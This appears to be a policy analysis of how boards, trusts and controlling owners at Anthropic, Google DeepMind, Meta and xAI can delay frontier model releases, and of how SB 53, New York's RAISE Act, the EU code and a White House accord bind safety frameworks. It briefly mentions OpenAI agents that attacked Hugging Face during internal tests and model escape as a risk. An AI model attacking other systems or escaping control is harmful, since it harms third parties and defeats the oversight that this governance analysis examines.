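In the general election, a single Class F share, held by a company the founders own, always carries 50.1% of the vote. Holders of Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, divide the remaining 49.9%. The founders' candidate for any of the three seats therefore wins even if every other shareholder votes against. Neither the founders nor the public can vote on the trust's four seats.

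According to Lichtenberg, the founders' 50.1% share follows the public vote unless a majority of the founders agree how to use it. With all seven founders still taking part, any four can therefore control the general vote. If there is no majority and Class A shareholders split 60 to 40, the founders' share splits the same way. The founders' share disappears once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

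The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stake. Without the special share, they would have lost votes as they gave shares away.

Anthropic needed its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that it had asked them to do so. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, quotes the company's reason from the prospectus, which is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

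Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, and both supply it with computing power. They hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters, so neither can punish a director for delaying a model. An ordinary listed company would have much less protection from its largest investors.

But investors are only one source of pressure to release a model. The founders' share doesn't help a non-executive who wants to stop Dario Amodei from releasing one, because Amodei helps control that share. Its effect depends on whether the founders care more about safety than investors do. They may, but a director is needed to enforce safety commitments when they don't.

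### The board before and after the share offering

Anthropic says it completed the share offering on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The table combines loops's account of the board as it stood in early October with Zinner's account of the new rules.

| Seats | Before the offering | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei | General election, in which the founders have 50.1% |
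| One | Investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi | The same general election |
| Four | The trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and left one seat empty | The trust elects all four, but one choice needs an additional approval |

The trust kept its four seats. The founders gained the power to fill Razavi's seat, which had belonged to the investors. This does not necessarily weaken support for safety on the board, because an investor's director may want a launch as much as any executive does. But unlike Razavi, whoever holds the seat in future will depend on the founders for it.

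The additional approval could matter more, though it changes little if it is a formality. If another party can refuse the trust's candidate indefinitely, the trust can be sure of filling only three of the seven seats.

Hastings co-founded Netflix and is the lead independent director. Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. All three are experienced, and Narasimhan's industry has to test its products before selling them. But none of them is an AI researcher, so they are likely to depend on the company's staff to explain an unfamiliar result, as the non-executives at HBOS depended on bankers.

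Daniela Amodei chairs the board. She is also the company's president and the chief executive's sister, so she would not count as independent under the British code. Hastings can do some of what a British senior independent director does, but an executive still runs the meetings.

She can sit on the nominating committee because Nasdaq does not require a "controlled company" to have an independent one. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust elects most of its board. Anthropic set up the trust as a check on its management, but the trust's power has allowed a manager onto the committee that hears about new trustees in advance.

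After the founders leave and their special share is gone, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years. Outside shareholders will then need longer to replace directors they dislike.

### Working the votes

Suppose the executives want to release a model and the trust's directors want to stop them. The table shows the votes against the executives first. It assumes that the third director from the general election supports the executives unless stated otherwise.

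| Who opposes the executives | All seven seats filled | One of the trust's seats empty |
|---|---|---|
| Every trust-elected director | 4–3, the opponents win | 3–3, a tie |
| All but one of the trust-elected directors | 3–4, the opponents lose | 2–4, the opponents lose |
| Every trust-elected director and the third director from the general election | 5–2, the opponents win | 4–2, the opponents win |

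Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. With the seat empty, even a unanimous vote by the trust's directors would therefore lose to the executives.

Anthropic adopted a new charter for the offering, and it is unclear whether the tie-break survived. Without a tie-break, a tied motion normally fails, so the result would depend on the motion. If the company needed the board's consent to release the model, a 3–3 vote would block the release. If the executives could release it on their own authority and the other directors had proposed stopping them, a 3–3 vote would let the release go ahead.

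A vote to dismiss Dario Amodei could have a different result, because he would presumably have a conflict of interest and lose his casting vote. If he also had to abstain, the three trust-elected directors could win 3–2.

The empty seat belonged to Jay Kreps, who resigned in May 2026. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October. Finding a director who understands the technology and does not work for a competitor is difficult, and loops presumes that Kreps left over a conflict of interest. But while the seat was empty, the trust's appointees did not hold the majority it was entitled to elect. Filling the seat was also one of the few things the trustees could do without having to persuade the executives.

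Even when every seat is filled, the directors elected by the trust must all agree to win a vote, unless they persuade another director to join them. If one of them trusts the chief executive's account of a test and votes accordingly, the executives have a majority.

### Overruling the trust

In 2023 Anthropic said that shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed, but it did not say how large. The required majority would rise over time, as the trust gained power and the company learned whether the arrangement worked.

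AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued early on that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The charter in force in October 2026 did not settle the matter. It required both the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares to turn the trust's share into an ordinary one. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

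After reading the first version of the prospectus, Mowshowitz reported that the founders, "with the employees", could overrule the trust. For the offering, Anthropic created another special class of shares, Class E, for employees other than the founders. These shares carry no right to profits and allow their holders to vote only on "certain limited matters". The trust's future may be one of them, which would fit Mowshowitz's report.

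An override has a reasonable purpose. The trustees choose their own successors, so without an override nobody could correct them if they neglected their duties or turned against the company's mission. Anthropic also argued in 2023 that it is rare to get a structure like this right on the first try.

The difficulty is that, on Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's founders and their staff would decide whether to override the trust. OpenAI, by contrast, needs the consent of California's attorney general, who has no stake in the next model, to end its agreement about the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's founders could not act alone, which limits their power, and many employees may well side with the trust. But employees might vote against it, much as OpenAI's staff revolted against their board in 2023, if the trust's directors blocked a launch and could not explain why without revealing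 confidential test results.

### Changing the Responsible Scaling Policy

The board has to approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Under the October 2024 version, it approved them in consultation with the trust, so the trustees could object to a change but not veto it.

The board's approval protects the policy less when one of the trust's seats is empty, as with a vote on a release. When all seven seats are filled, the three directors from the general election need at least one of the trust's four to pass a change. If one of the trust's seats is empty and the chief executive's tie-break still applies, those three, the executives and one ally, can loosen the policy even if every director the trust has elected objects. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, after Kreps had left, though there is no sign that the directors disagreed about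 it.

The most important revision was version 3.0, in February 2026. In it, Anthropic dropped its promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, because it thought that stopping alone would help less careful rivals.

Anthropic's newer promise, to delay a model that can automate AI research, applies only while the company has a clear lead. Several developers now have models of similar strength, so the promise may never apply. A director who wanted to invoke it would have to convince colleagues that Anthropic was well ahead, and the company's executives would have an incentive to describe the race as close.

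According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four directors in the same month as version 3.0. Its directors therefore either accepted the rewrite or did not yet have the votes to stop it. If they accepted it, Anthropic's argument may have convinced them, and a voting rule cannot protect a commitment that directors no longer believe in.

When the board approved the change in February, it released the executives from a commitment instead of enforcing one. A lender can release a borrower from a debt because the lender is owed the money, but Anthropic made its safety promises to the public, which had no vote. The board had the authority to approve the change, but requiring its approval protects a commitment only if it sometimes refuses. Changing the policy openly was still much better than letting executives break the old one in secret, as Costa did with his board's plan to sell the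 company.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic's board enforces the company's safety commitments, because the company publishes the versions of its safety policy that the directors approved, but not any drafts they sent back. If the directors rejected two weaker drafts before approving version 3.0, for example, they were doing their job without outsiders knowing.

The timing of a change is easier to check. Anthropic's board could prevent last-minute loosening of the kind seen at HBOS by requiring that any change that loosens the policy take effect only after the next major release. Executives could still remove a bad rule, but not in order to release a particular model. They would object that AI moves too fast for such a delay. For some technical rules they would be right, so the board might allow exceptions with the trust's consent.

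### What Anthropic told investors about its mission

In the prospectus, Anthropic describes its governance as "novel" and warns investors that it must balance their financial interests against its mission and the people its conduct affects. The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lichtenberg quotes a warning from the filing that owners of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

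These warnings help a non-executive who wants to delay a model. Anthropic told investors before they bought shares in November that it might put the public ahead of profits, so they have less ground to complain when it does.

Mowshowitz thought the filing weakened this message. In his reading, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down how much it would sacrifice for safety, and said it would not slow down alone. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to speed up its own AI research. A director who proposed slowing that research would be opposing the business plan that investors had just funded.

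The pause in general releases that Dario Amodei announced a month later is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading, because a company can keep training models and using them internally without releasing them to the public. The pause does suggest that the executives will give something up for safety, but they can also end it unless the board has decided otherwise.

The public offering both eased and added to the financial pressure on the directors. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. According to Zinner, its contractual commitments for the twelve months from the end of September are about $70.7 billion, so it could probably afford to delay a model for a few months. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and it can't pay for those without selling a great deal of AI. Some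 suppliers also have contractual rights if Anthropic falls behind on its payments, though Zinner notes that this does not show that any of them has pressured the company.

Being listed also makes it easier to sue the directors for failing to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, a shareholder would have needed 2% of the company, worth about $19 billion, to sue. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, which is about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. A charity or a group of worried individuals could afford that. But the legal test strongly favors directors, so a lawsuit is more likely to cause embarrassment than to delay a model.

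### If the directors wanted to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic's executives decide to end the pause and release a new model. The risk report says the model's safeguards are adequate. The directors elected by the trust read the report and think it is wrong.

Anthropic's board might read a risk report too late to affect a decision, because it normally receives the report after the executives have decided. The exception is a report that relies heavily on marginal risk, and the executives have some control over which arguments they use. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, reviews major releases beforehand and can halt them.

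The directors would also be setting their judgement of the safeguards against that of a chief executive who knows far more about the model. The safety and risk committee could hire its own technical advisers, but they would help only if they started work before the report arrived.

If the directors reached a vote and won it, they would be harder to remove afterwards than most non-executives. The founders could not vote them out, and neither could Amazon, Google or the public. Only the trustees could remove them, unless the founders and employees overruled the trust.

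The four directors would do better to act before a dispute over a particular model arises. They could pass a resolution barring the release of any model above a certain level of capability without the board's consent. The executives would then have to win a vote to release such a model, and a tie would block the release unless someone had a casting vote. If the trust had filled its fourth seat, its directors could pass the resolution 4–3 without any founder's support.

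## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI under controlling owners

At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, one or two founders have enough votes in the parent company to replace the whole board, whereas no single shareholder at OpenAI or Anthropic can vote out the directors most likely to block a release. Google DeepMind began in London, so UK company law applies directly to part of it.

### DeepMind's British companies

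Google DeepMind is a division of Google, not a company. Google created it in 2023 by combining DeepMind, a laboratory it had bought in 2014, with its research group Google Brain. The British part consists mainly of DeepMind Technologies Limited, which carries out research, and DeepMind Holdings Limited, which owns the research company's only share. Alphabet, Google's parent, ultimately controls both, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. A third company, DeepMind Labs Limited, has an insolvency record, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*.

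The two directors of DeepMind Technologies are Kenneth Yi, an attorney, and Valentine Bohan, a business executive. Yi joined the board on 24 January 2014, the same day that all three founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) and the outside investors Jaan Tallinn and Luke Nosek resigned as directors (Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*). The directors of the holding company are Yi and Paul Manicle, a regional controller (Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED*).

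All three current directors give Google offices as their addresses. If they work for Google, none of them is independent in the British sense. This is normal for a wholly owned subsidiary. The board of Google UK, for example, consists of a financial controller and a legal director, and it chose not to adopt a recognised governance code, according to Google UK's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*.

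In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). He chairs a division, not a board as a British company chairman would, and he has not been a director of DeepMind Technologies since 2014.

### Duties to a company with one shareholder

Yi and Bohan owe DeepMind Technologies the same duties as any director of a British company. In practice those duties do little to constrain Alphabet, because it controls DeepMind Holdings, the company's only shareholder. A sole shareholder can forgive most breaches if the company is solvent and the act was lawful. According to Companies House, DeepMind Holdings also has the right to appoint or remove the directors, so it may not need the removal procedure in section 168 of the Companies Act 2006.

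Somebody whose instructions a board habitually follows can become a "shadow director" and owe a director's general duties. Parliament gave parent companies a further advantage by providing that they do not become shadow directors, for the purposes of these duties, merely because a subsidiary's board follows their instructions.

Yi and Bohan might struggle to find out in time if a new Gemini model, the main product of Google DeepMind's research, was too dangerous to release. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, managers give information on compliance and research collaborations "to the Alphabet board", and DeepMind's directors then share in it. Other Alphabet companies employ all the staff.

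The two directors also cannot veto a model's release, because Google puts the models on sale. DeepMind Technologies sells research services to the rest of the group, for £1,325 million in 2024. The directors could refuse to supply more research, but their owner could replace them. So although UK law applies directly to DeepMind, it does not give anyone there much power over a launch. The non-executives who might have that power sit on Alphabet's board in the United States.

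### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their control over the technology before they sold the company. According to 9to5Google, citing an article in the magazine *1843*, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement would prevent Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and would give an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. The board's membership was not publicly known, though all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

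A source told the magazine that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. But after the sale Google controlled both parties to it, so if Google broke the agreement, directors Google had chosen would have decided whether DeepMind sued its own parent. The founders needed someone outside the group with the right to enforce the agreement, as California's attorney general has at OpenAI. Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement gave anyone that right.

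DeepMind also set up a panel of independent reviewers in 2016, after concerns about its use of patient data from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. Research Professional News reported that the panel ended when DeepMind handed its health unit to Google. Google said the move would help expand the unit's app for clinicians.

The DeepMind founders' last known attempt to gain more independence from Google failed in 2021. DeepMind's managers had proposed a partial spin-out or a legal structure used by nonprofits, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google ended the talks that April. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Google had funded the laboratory for seven years and had little commercial reason to give up control. The founders had no vote, though they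 could have resigned in protest.

### Who decides whether to release a model

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a listed level of dangerous capability can be released to the public only after "the appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify that function, but Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases.

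Alphabet directors sit with senior managers on another body, the AGI Futures Council. It can warn the board about long-term dangers and make recommendations, but it does not approve launches.

Non-executives have no clear right to approve changes to the framework either. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review new versions, which could mean Alphabet's board or a group of managers. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April update, describes the revision as an improvement but calls its new governance section "thin".

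The framework also lets Google argue from marginal risk, taking into account what rival models with few safeguards can already do. Anthropic's board and trust must both approve a risk report that relies heavily on this argument, but Google has named no director who must approve Google's use of it.

In August 2026 Google decided to move a unit of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which also runs the company's lobbying. The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that staff feared they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Separating testers from the people who build the models can make them more independent, but not if their new managers also have reasons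 to want favourable results. A reporting line from the unit to Alphabet's independent directors would address much of this concern.

Google's internal process can delay a model's release. In September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Under the process Google has described, it could make or reverse that decision without any non-executive's vote.

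### The owners and their boards

The founders of all three parent companies hold shares with extra votes, so they control a much larger percentage of the votes than they own of the equity.

| Developer | Parent company | Who controls the vote | Share of votes | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52.7% together in June 2026 | Delaware |
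| Meta's AI division | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% in 2025 | Delaware |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% before SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 | Texas |

SpaceX issued new shares to buy xAI, so Musk's percentage will have changed, but he was the leading shareholder in both companies and is unlikely to have lost his majority. At Alphabet, neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone, so if one sided with the independent directors, the other could not remove those directors without support from outside shareholders.

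On paper, Alphabet's board is more independent of management than Anthropic's. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), seven of its ten directors are independent, and the other three are Page, Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai, the board's only executive officer. The seven could outvote the other three to order a delay or dismiss Pichai. But four of the seven have served for more than nine years, a warning sign on the British list, and shareholders elect every director annually and can remove any director without giving a reason.

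In October 2025 Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee of independent directors to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Its chair, Roger Ferguson, is a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve and also chairs the audit committee. AI safety plausibly falls within the new committee's remit, and the chair of the board mentioned generative AI when describing the committee. But Alphabet's summary of its duties does not mention frontier models or a power to stop one.

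One shareholder proposal at Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting concerned the board's oversight of AI, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026). All ten shareholder proposals failed. A proposal to give every share one vote won about 31% of the vote overall, but an estimated 96% among shareholders who were not insiders.

Meta's board assigns risk oversight to its audit and risk oversight committee, which also supervises the accounts. Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive. xAI's safety framework of August 2025 made staff called "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but dropped that status in 2024. A controlling owner can remove even a commitment in the company's constitution if the law requires only a shareholder vote that the owner can win.

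### When independent directors delay a model

A listed developer might have ten directors, seven of them independent, and a founder who is chief executive and holds 55% of the shareholder votes. Suppose a new model fails a safety test and the seven independent directors vote to delay its release for three months. The founder must obey them as chief executive, but can use the shareholder votes to replace them.

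In the UK, the founder can demand a shareholders' meeting. The directors have 21 days to call it and must hold it within 28 days of sending the notice, so they can make the founder wait about seven weeks. The founder then has enough votes to remove all seven directors and appoint people who favour the launch. This would end the launch delay about six weeks early, whereas a one-month delay would have finished before the meeting.

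Under the standard articles, the founder can order the old board to release the model only with the support of 75% of the votes cast. If the company has a main listing in London, the other shareholders also vote separately on new independent directors, though the founder can win a second vote about three months later. In the meantime, the founder could appoint directors who do not claim to be independent.

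The new directors must still use their own judgement, but this is only a modest safeguard because the founder can look for people who sincerely think the test was too strict.

In Delaware, a majority shareholder can usually remove directors without giving a reason. If the company's charter allows shareholders to act by written consent, the majority shareholder can replace the board the same day by signing a document. Otherwise, they have to wait for a shareholder meeting.

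Edward Lampert, who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, did something similar in 2019. A committee of independent directors wanted to liquidate part of the business. Lampert used written consent to change the bylaws so that liquidation was harder to approve, and removed two directors who supported it. Vice Chancellor Laster ruled in 2024 that a controlling shareholder who intervenes like this must not knowingly or recklessly harm the company. He found that Lampert had met this standard because he honestly and reasonably believed that liquidation would destroy value. (Lampert lost on a separate claim about the price he later paid to buy out the other shareholders.) A founder who thought a safety delay would ruin the company could make the same argument.

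In Texas, majority shareholders can remove directors without cause at a meeting called for that purpose, unless the company's own rules provide otherwise. A majority owner can always call a meeting, with as little as ten days' notice. Texas also lets many companies require a shareholder to own up to 3% of the shares, or $30 billion worth at a $1 trillion company, before suing on the company's behalf.

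### What independent directors can still do

An owner with the legal power to replace a board may still decide against using it because of the consequences. Dismissing seven directors because they wanted another safety test would be front-page news, and customers and staff would want to know what testing had found. The owner would also have to recruit new independent directors for the audit committee quickly, and candidates would know why their predecessors had been dismissed.

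Directors can also resign before the owner removes them. If a director of a listed US company resigns over a disagreement about how it is run, the company must disclose the disagreement within four business days and publish any letter the director writes about it. A director who resigns from DeepMind Technologies gets no such publicity, because Companies House records the date of a resignation but not the reason.

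All seven independent directors of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company, resigned together in September 2024. Chief executive Anne Wojcicki, who had about 49% of the votes, wanted to take the company private. The directors wrote publicly that she had not made an acceptable offer and that they disagreed with her about the company's direction. Because she had so much voting power, they chose to leave instead of fighting her.

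When 23andMe's independent directors resigned, every investor learned of their dispute with Anne Wojcicki, but she kept her job as chief executive and the company appointed new directors the next month. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a nonprofit that Wojcicki led then bought most of the business. Directors who resigned over a dangerous AI model would warn the public, which could matter a great deal if regulators or customers acted on the warning. But they would also give up the votes they were using to delay the model.

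Litigation has changed a controlling owner's plans at least once. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth while keeping control. A committee of independent directors approved the plan, but shareholders sued, and Zuckerberg dropped it in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. He had a personal interest in the plan, and Delaware courts examine such deals much more closely than an ordinary product launch. Shareholders who sued over the early release of a model would probably face the more lenient test that courts apply to business decisions.

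## Laws and agreements that bind developers to their safety frameworks

A controlling owner can replace directors who delay a model, but the company must still obey the law under their replacements. California and the European Union now require large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, and New York is due to do the same in January 2027. The heads of six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

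A legal requirement gives a non-executive director a stronger argument against skipping a promised test. The director can say that skipping it would be illegal, not only that the company should keep its word. Delaware directors may not knowingly allow the company to break the law, even if the fine would cost less than the delay.

| Instrument | Who it binds | Main requirement | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
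|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York's attorney general | Signed, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
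| Safety chapter of the EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | Follow a framework and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Under the EU's AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside assessor and a board committee | None | Nobody with legal powers | Voluntary |

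### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs exceed. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Only certain causes count, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

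The developer must then follow its framework. By the time it releases each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the developer is following its framework.

The law lists topics that a framework must cover, including internal governance, but leaves most of the content to the developer. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law doesn't require board approval. Executives may therefore be able to loosen a promise on their own shortly before a launch, although they would soon have to disclose the change.

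OpenAI has two safety frameworks, and it promises less in the one it wrote for SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain, the company risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks that one, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026. The Preparedness Framework includes a promise to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level, but the Frontier Governance Framework does not. The Preparedness Framework also provides for outside parties to test models and safeguards, whereas the newer document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The company could still break the law by lying about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever framework the lie concerned. But a director who wants to use SB 53 to enforce a promise has to check that it is in the Frontier Governance Framework.

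Making a safety framework legally binding doesn't make its wording clearer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards in its framework. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the High level for cybersecurity, but replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act alone over long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A non-executive director who raised the issue before the release would have had the same dispute over wording with the company's lawyers.

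The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.0002% of the value of a developer worth $500 billion. Only the attorney general can seek the fine, so a director or a member of the public can't sue for it. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a private class action brought under California's computer-fraud law over the Hugging Face attack.

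SB 53 may help non-executives more through its rules on whistleblowers. A large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. It must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. The law therefore gives a non-executive at OpenAI or Anthropic a basis for asking to see the reports. Paul Moore's warnings at HBOS went to the executives he was complaining about, and a rule like this would have put his warnings before the whole board.

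### New York and Washington

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

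A director could have used that ban to oppose even a release that complied with the company's own framework. Under the amended law, as in California, the director has to base an objection on what the company promised. New York does add an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

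The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but it appears to have displaced neither law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, which stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Duball reported on 30 September 2026 that Congress was still at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation.

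### The EU code and the people who oversee risk

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe, with stricter duties for models that carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries this risk. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

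Under the safety chapter, a company gives the Commission its full framework and publishes a summary where that would help to manage the risks. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable by the framework's criteria. The company makes that judgement itself, but the Commission can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. A developer with €20 billion of annual turnover could face a fine of €600 million. An outvoted non-executive at an AI developer can therefore warn a regulator with power over the product, as a director of a British bank can.

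The chapter also deals with who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. Signatories have to divide the work between four roles:

- **Oversight** of the company's whole process for managing the risks.
- **Ownership** of the risks themselves, for example by the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** of the people who own the risks.
- **Assurance**, which means checking that the process is adequate and reporting to those who oversee it.

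To satisfy the Commission on oversight, a company can assign it to a committee of the "management body in its supervisory function" or to another suitable independent body. At a large German company, that phrase means the supervisory board. On a unitary board, it most naturally means the non-executives, although it could also mean the whole board when it is supervising management. The executive who supports and monitors the risk owners shouldn't also run research or product development, and HBOS had no similar arrangement.

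Signatories also promise each role enough staff, money, computing power and information. This is useful for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has no known staff of its own, because its members could tell the executives that the company has already agreed to provide staff.

But the code doesn't require the overseers to approve a release. A board committee could review the company's process every quarter, find it sound, and learn about a particular model after its release. A company can also choose a different arrangement if it persuades the Commission that the arrangement works. Google, for example, might point to its AGI Futures Council, but senior managers sit on the council alongside Alphabet's directors, so the Commission would have good reason to ask how independent it is.

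### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump met AI executives at the White House and published a one-page accord on his social media site (Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*). According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), Trump signed it with six executives: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Elon Musk, who founded xAI; and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Unless their boards have also adopted the accord, the executives can probably abandon it without asking anyone.

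Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It also makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
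3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An "independent committee of the board" oversees and receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external assessors. It also has some responsibility for dealing with the issues they find.

For a non-executive director, the best part of the accord is its provision for direct reports. If the company follows the fourth layer, the committee hears from the people running the controls and from the outside assessor, instead of relying on the chief executive's summary. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, which matters because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal tests.

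The accord calls for the committee to be independent, but the main news reports mention neither a definition of independence nor a power for the committee to stop anything. The committee's chair could argue that directors can't deal with a serious problem unless they can hold back the model until staff have fixed it. Executives could reply that overseeing a repair is different from ordering one. A board could settle this by giving its committee an explicit power to halt tests and releases.

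The external assessor's task is also narrower than it sounds. Controls can operate as a company intended and still be too weak. An assessor who checks only whether they operate as intended would have no reason to object to a badly designed set of tests, or to a safety framework that executives had loosened the week before.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could publicly name a company that broke its commitments, but it would need legal powers to do much more.

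Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The committee needn't be new either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet could put forward existing board committees, and OpenAI's could already halt releases. At Meta, the audit and risk oversight committee could presumably take on the role without changing who has the final say.

Since the accord, OpenAI has taken the clearest public step by letting four outside organisations assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI says this meets the accord, a claim Mowshowitz (2026) calls plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic had already pledged, before the accord, to admit embedded evaluators. Similar announcements from Google, Meta and xAI are harder to find.

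Supporters see the accord as a reasonable first step. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". The text allows for Congress to turn the four steps into law later.

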